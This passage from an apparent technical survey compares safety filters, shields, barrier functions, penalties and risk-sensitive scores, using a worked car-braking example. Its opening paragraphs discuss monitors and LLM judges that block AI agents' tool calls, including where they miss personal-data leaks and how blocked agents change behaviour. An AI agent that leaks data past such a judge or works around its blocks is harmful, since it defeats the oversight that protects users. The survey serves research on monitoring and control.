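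*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent's state by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be reversed. Its monitor detected 94.7% of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with 11.8% false alarms. But the violation labels depend mainly on which tools and files the agent used, so they cannot distinguish an email with the private details removed from one that leaks them. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks counted as violations. The detection rate therefore measures agreement with these labels, which may differ from actual harm.

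Some important rules can be enforced without judging content. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the examples of a daily spending cap, which a program can enforce by keeping a running total, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access, which it can enforce by recording whether access has been revoked. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs a judge, usually another language model, that will sometimes be wrong.

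Such a judge can stop an agent from finishing its tasks. In one of Ray's experiments, a strict judge reduced harmful outcomes from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changed what the agent did next, and some harmful outcomes occurred only with the judge on. We therefore cannot fully predict how an agent will behave with a judge from records of it working without one. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this problem because it covers every sequence of permitted calls, including those an agent makes after a refusal.

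Another reply is to certify only a narrow class of harm, such as irreversible calls, and leave the rest to written policies and fallible judges. This gives up any guarantee about content. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are only as good as the model's reasoning and the policies it receives. Having a judge supply one of the facts used by a certified shield would not by itself restore the guarantee. If the judge misses 5% of messages that contain personal information, and an agent tries to send ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40% if the errors are independent. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a judge that misses only about one such message in 200, and that judge would probably have to block many more harmless messages.

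## One braking problem under every rule: what the methods share and where they differ

The problem of the car facing the wall is simple enough to work through by hand under each rule. The car is travelling at 10 m/s, and full braking slows it by between 4 and 6 m/s², so it needs between 8.33 and 12.5 m to stop. Every half second, the controller chooses either to brake fully or to coast at 10 m/s. Coasting earns a small reward for progress. For rules that need probabilities, we assume that every deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s² is equally likely.

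### What each rule chooses

Coasting for half a second uses up 5 m.

| Distance to the wall | Brake now | Coast, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| 17 m | Always stops in time | 12 m left: crashes with a probability of 8.3% |
| 13 m | Always stops in time | 8 m left: always crashes |
| 10 m | Crashes with a probability of 50% | 5 m left: always crashes |

A controller that uses the average score and looks only half a second ahead detects the collision too late to prevent it. From 13 m, braking leaves the car 8.5 to 8.75 m from the wall after half a second, and coasting leaves it 8 m away. The car doesn't reach the wall in either case, so the controller chooses to coast because coasting earns more reward for progress. The same happens at 8 m. At 3 m, the controller predicts a collision whether the car brakes or coasts, and the car hits the wall at 8 m/s or more.

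Suppose instead that the score covers the whole time until the car stops or crashes, with a reward of 1 for coasting and a penalty of 10 for a crash. The car now brakes at 13 m and at 10 m. At 17 m it coasts, because the expected penalty of 10 × 8.3% ≈ 0.83 is less than the reward of 1. Counting equal-sized tiles would give a crash risk of 12% instead of 8.3%, because the possible stopping distances span 4.17 m and the last 0.5 m is beyond the wall.

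Under a worst-case rule, the car brakes at 17 m, because it might need 12.5 m to stop and coasting would leave only 12 m. A shield with a 10% risk limit allows the car to brake or coast.

If the backup is full braking and must work for every deceleration in the range, a backup check gives the same results as the worst-case rule. A gentler backup would make the check more conservative. With a backup that brakes at 3 m/s², for example, stopping takes 16.7 m, so the check would forbid coasting at any distance below 21.7 m.

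In the earlier conformal example, 99 test stops gave a forecast of 10 m and a 90% margin of 1.8 m. The rule therefore requires 11.8 m for braking and allows coasting at 17 m. If all decelerations are equally likely, 11.9% of stops need more than 11.8 m, so this margin covers about 88% of stops. The difference from 90% is within the usual variation for 99 errors.

| Rule | At 17 m | At 13 m | At 10 m |
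|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, half a second ahead | Coast | Coast | Coast |
| Average score until the car stops, penalty 10 | Coast | Brake | Brake |
| Worst case | Brake | Brake | Nothing passes |
| Risk limit of 10% | Either | Brake | Nothing passes |
| Backup check, full braking | Brake | Brake | Nothing passes |
| Conformal margin, 90% | Either | Brake | Nothing passes |

A control barrier function like SPARC's would intervene earlier. The spare room, h, is the distance to the wall minus the longest possible stopping distance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step version in which h may fall by at most α(h) in one step. Suppose α(h) is h/2. At 20 m, the spare room is 7.5 m, and coasting would cut it to 2.5 m, below the 3.75 m minimum. The filter therefore requires some braking, although the car could coast for this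 step and still stop before the wall. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a way to combine this condition with the safety value function, so that the value can fall while the system is far from danger.

Unlike model predictive shielding, gatekeeper looks for later times to switch to the backup. This never helps with the wall, because a car that can coast and then stop can also stop now, but it can help when the hazard moves. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot in a corridor with a side pocket where it can hide from an obstacle that fills the corridor and moves faster than it does. Model predictive shielding checked only a switch to the backup after the next 0.1-second step. It left the robot's ordinary controller in charge 55% of the time, and the robot never reached its goal.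 Gatekeeper checked switching times up to ten seconds ahead. It left the ordinary controller in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal. These figures are averages over only five trials, but the paper also proves that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts.

### When no action passes

At 10 m, four of the rules reject both actions. A car that had followed the worst-case rule from a safe starting point would never be in this position if the rule's assumptions held, but they can fail, for example if the wall comes into view late or the road is wet. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that in practice, unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise often leave a predictive controller with no plan that meets its hard constraints.

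A controller that chose at random, as the Delft tile controller did, would crash in 75% of cases. Braking every time halves the chance of a crash compared with coasting, and any rule that measures how badly an action fails will rank braking above coasting. The safety value is −2.5 m for braking and −7.5 m for coasting. Under the conformal rule, braking falls short by 1.8 m and coasting by 6.8 m. A filter with a stored backup continues that backup.

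With more actions, the best action can depend on the measure. Suppose the car could also swerve, with a 30% chance of hitting a parked lorry at full speed. Swerving has the lowest probability of a crash, but braking has the least severe worst case, an impact at 4.5 m/s. An engineer has to decide in advance whether the probability of a crash or its worst-case severity matters more.

Predictive controllers often build this ranking into the optimisation. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which permit a violation of size ε but add a penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε² to the objective being minimised. The linear term can prevent unnecessary violations. Suppose a car gains 1 point for each metre of progress and should stop at a line. With a penalty of 100ε² alone, its best choice is to overshoot by half a centimetre, because the penalty for a tiny violation is smaller than the gain. With a linear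 penalty of 2ε, the penalty for any overshoot exceeds the gain. For convex problems, a large enough linear term allows a violation only when the constraint can't be met, and otherwise gives the same solution as a hard constraint.

### Four questions about each method

The table compares the main methods on how they treat uncertainty, outcomes and the time after the prediction ends.

| Method | How it counts the unknown | How it combines outcomes | What it assumes beyond the horizon | What it guarantees |
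|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile score | Bounds, with all reachable tiles counted equally | Average over the final tiles | A final tile marked safe stays safe | Nothing |
| Weighted-cost planner | Forecast probabilities | Weighted sum of costs | Nothing explicit | Nothing |
| Safety value function | Bounds on the disturbance | Smallest distance to failure under the worst disturbance | No horizon once the values stop changing | No failure, if the bounds hold and the values are correct |
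| Strict shield | A list of possible next states | One unsafe outcome rules out the action | No horizon | No failure, if the model includes every transition and every fatal state |
| Probabilistic shield | A probability for each outcome | Probability-weighted sum | Depends on the version | A limit on the risk of a whole run, if the probabilities are right and the limit applies to the run instead of each step |
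| Backup check | A model, with or without bounds | Pass or fail | The backup ends where it can keep the system safe | No failure, if the system starts in a recoverable state and the predictions hold |
| Conformal margin | Past prediction errors | Pass or fail within the margin | Nothing, unless combined with a backup | A chosen probability that the margin holds, on average, if new cases resemble the old ones |

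The methods that guarantee safety indefinitely all account for what happens beyond the prediction horizon. They either repeat the calculation until the result stops changing or require the predicted trajectory to end in a safe state. A heavier penalty or a wider margin doesn't remove the need for this.

Whether a method treats uncertainty as worst-case or probabilistic depends less on its design. Schoellig and colleagues list both versions of reachability, barrier functions and predictive safety filters. The three differ more in when they do their calculations. Reachability computes the safe region in advance. A barrier function is usually easier to obtain but tends to cover only part of the safe region. A predictive filter never computes the whole region and instead searches for a new backup trajectory at every step, so it has to solve a larger problem while the system is running.

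### When scoring and shielding agree

A score can give the same protection as a shield under certain conditions. Suppose a controller compares a list of plans, each with a total task reward between 0 and M. The controller subtracts a penalty C from any plan whose predicted set touches a fatal state at any step. It also subtracts C if the final predicted set is not entirely inside a region where the system can be kept safe forever. A shield that applied the same two tests would accept exactly the plans without a penalty.

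If C is greater than M, every accepted plan scores at least 0 and every rejected plan scores at most M − C, which is negative. So the top-scoring plan passes the shield whenever any plan on the list does.

In the braking problem, M is 1, so a penalty of 2 is enough. At 17 m, braking scores 0 and coasting scores 1 − 2 = −1. The penalty can be this small because the controller subtracts all of it whenever a crash is possible, instead of multiplying it by the crash probability.

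The agreement continues after the first step. The rest of the plan is still safe, and the controller can extend it by a step that stays in the final region. As long as the list always includes this extended plan, the controller always has an acceptable plan. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

### Removing the conditions

A controller that scores only the end of each plan can accept a plan that passes through a fatal state, as in the earlier example of the drone and the pillar.

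Suppose the controller scores every step but multiplies the penalty by the probability of a crash. With a penalty of 10, it coasts at distances between 16.9 and 17.5 m, where a shield would make it brake. Raising the penalty to 1,000 shrinks this range to about 6 mm, which almost restores the agreement. But as Zhong and colleagues argued, no finite penalty is enough if the model is sufficiently wrong about the risk.

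Without the condition on the final region, the score fails at 13 m, as in the half-second example. The first possible crash after coasting comes 1.5 seconds from now, so any shorter prediction misses it. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (Yin, So and colleagues, 2025) studies this weakness in model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random command sequences and averages them, giving exponentially more weight to those that score better. Engineers often add a large penalty for every predicted step in a forbidden state, but this penalty doesn't account for dangers beyond the horizon.

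Yin and colleagues trained a network to estimate the worst future violation from each state and added a penalty based on that estimate. In a simulation of a small racing car with a target speed of 12 m/s, their best controller crashed in 4% of runs, compared with 98% for ordinary MPPI. A version with a simpler barrier, based only on the track's edges, crashed in 46%. The best controller also sampled more efficiently, so the learned barrier does not explain the whole improvement. In a drone simulation, it was the only controller that avoided crashing at every horizon tested. With a short horizon, it began to descend before its predictions reached the obstacles. The network only approximates a safe region, so the controller's safety is not proven.

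The proof also assumes that the controller carries out the top-scoring plan, but MPPI carries out an average of its sampled plans. If steering left and steering right both avoid a post, their average may steer straight into it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged command may break the constraint even if every plan with a significant weight satisfies it. The averaging is safe if the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe commands is also safe, but obstacles usually make the set non-convex. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) adds that MPPI can choose badly when none of its random samples is safe, even though a safe plan may exist.

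Smoothing can cause the opposite error. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) describes controllers that merge several barrier functions into one with a "soft minimum", which is easier to optimise than the true minimum. A common formula for two barriers is

−(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂)),

where κ controls the smoothing. If a robot has 0.1 m to spare on both sides of a gap and κ is 5, the result is about −0.04, so the controller treats a passable gap as blocked. In this case the score is stricter than the shield.

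If the predictions are wrong, scoring and shielding can agree on an unsafe action. At 13 m, both allow braking, but a car that slows at only 3.5 m/s² would still hit the wall.

### Penalties over an unlimited future

A score that covers the whole future needs no separate test of the final region. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, with such a score, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best controller both safe and optimal for its task. Their theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that, once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps, T.

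The required penalty depends on how much the controller discounts the future. Suppose each reward counts γ times as much as one a step earlier, and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. Their formula then shows that the following penalty is enough:

[ (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γ^T.

| Discount factor γ | Failure within 4 steps | Failure within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 4.2 million |

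If a car travelling at 10 m/s is known to brake at 5 m/s² and can no longer stop in time, it hits the wall within two seconds, or four steps. A penalty of 8 would therefore be enough for a controller that discounts the future only slightly. For one that discounts it heavily, the penalty has to grow exponentially with the time to failure.

However, penalties are unsuitable when a small risk is allowed. Suppose an operator accepts crashes in 1% of runs when the car is 17 m away. Coasting leads to a crash in 8.3% of runs, so the best permitted policy coasts at random in 12% of them. A controller that maximises its expected score always coasts if the penalty for a crash is below 12 and never coasts if it is above 12. At exactly 12, the two actions score equally, so the controller can coast at any frequency without changing its expected score. Massiani and colleagues use an example of this kind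 to show that no penalty can reliably enforce a non-zero risk limit.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a sum of rewards can rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, since a learning program rarely finds the best policy. With very few exceptions, a sum of rewards cannot rank policies by safety first and use performance only to break ties. This is compatible with the theorem about large penalties, which concerns only the best policy.

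Some requirements concern what a system could do, such as "always be able to stop". In a single known environment, an engineer can express this by giving a negative reward to every state from which the car cannot stop. But those states depend on the brakes and the road. A reward that is correct for a dry road will miss some of them on a wet one, whereas a backup check can recalculate them from an updated model.

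### Between the average and the worst case

An exponential average lets engineers choose a point between the ordinary average and the worst case. If an action has a random cost, its score is

J = (1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θ × cost)),

where θ sets the attitude to risk, and lower scores are better. At θ = 0, J is defined as the ordinary average. In a paper that applies this formula to continuous motion, van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, prove that J rises steadily with θ unless the cost is certain. It approaches the best possible cost as θ goes to minus infinity and the worst as θ goes to plus infinity.

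For the car at 17 m, we assign braking a penalty of 1 for lost time. Coasting has a penalty of 0 if the car stops and 10 if it crashes.

| θ | Score for coasting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.09 | Coast |
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.83 | Coast |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | Brake |
| 1 | 7.52 | Brake |
| 3 | 9.17 | Brake |
| Towards infinity | Towards 10 | Brake |

The controller's choice changes at a θ of about 0.04. It accepts any crash risk below 10% when θ = 0, but only risks below about 0.008% when θ = 1. A finite θ makes the controller much more cautious, but it doesn't turn the score into a shield, because the reward for progress still outweighs a small enough risk of a crash.

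Van den Broek and colleagues also applied the method to regions with constant end costs, much like the values in the tile score. Regions with negative costs are targets, those with positive costs are threats, and everywhere else has zero cost. In one simulation, a randomly disturbed point started on the border between a target with a cost of −10 and an equally wide threat with a cost of 10. They ran it 1,000 times for each of four values of θ, from −1 to 3. As θ increased, the most common total cost rose, but very high costs became rarer. The region costs applied only at the end of each run, so passing through the threat earlier did not add to the total.

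In their model, the best decision as θ goes to infinity is to do nothing, which is not the safest control. The random disturbances are unbounded, so they could carry the point into the threat whatever the controller does. The worst region is therefore the same for every action, and steering only adds to the cost. A worst-case rule needs either bounded disturbances, as in the braking problem, or a way to rank actions that can all fail.
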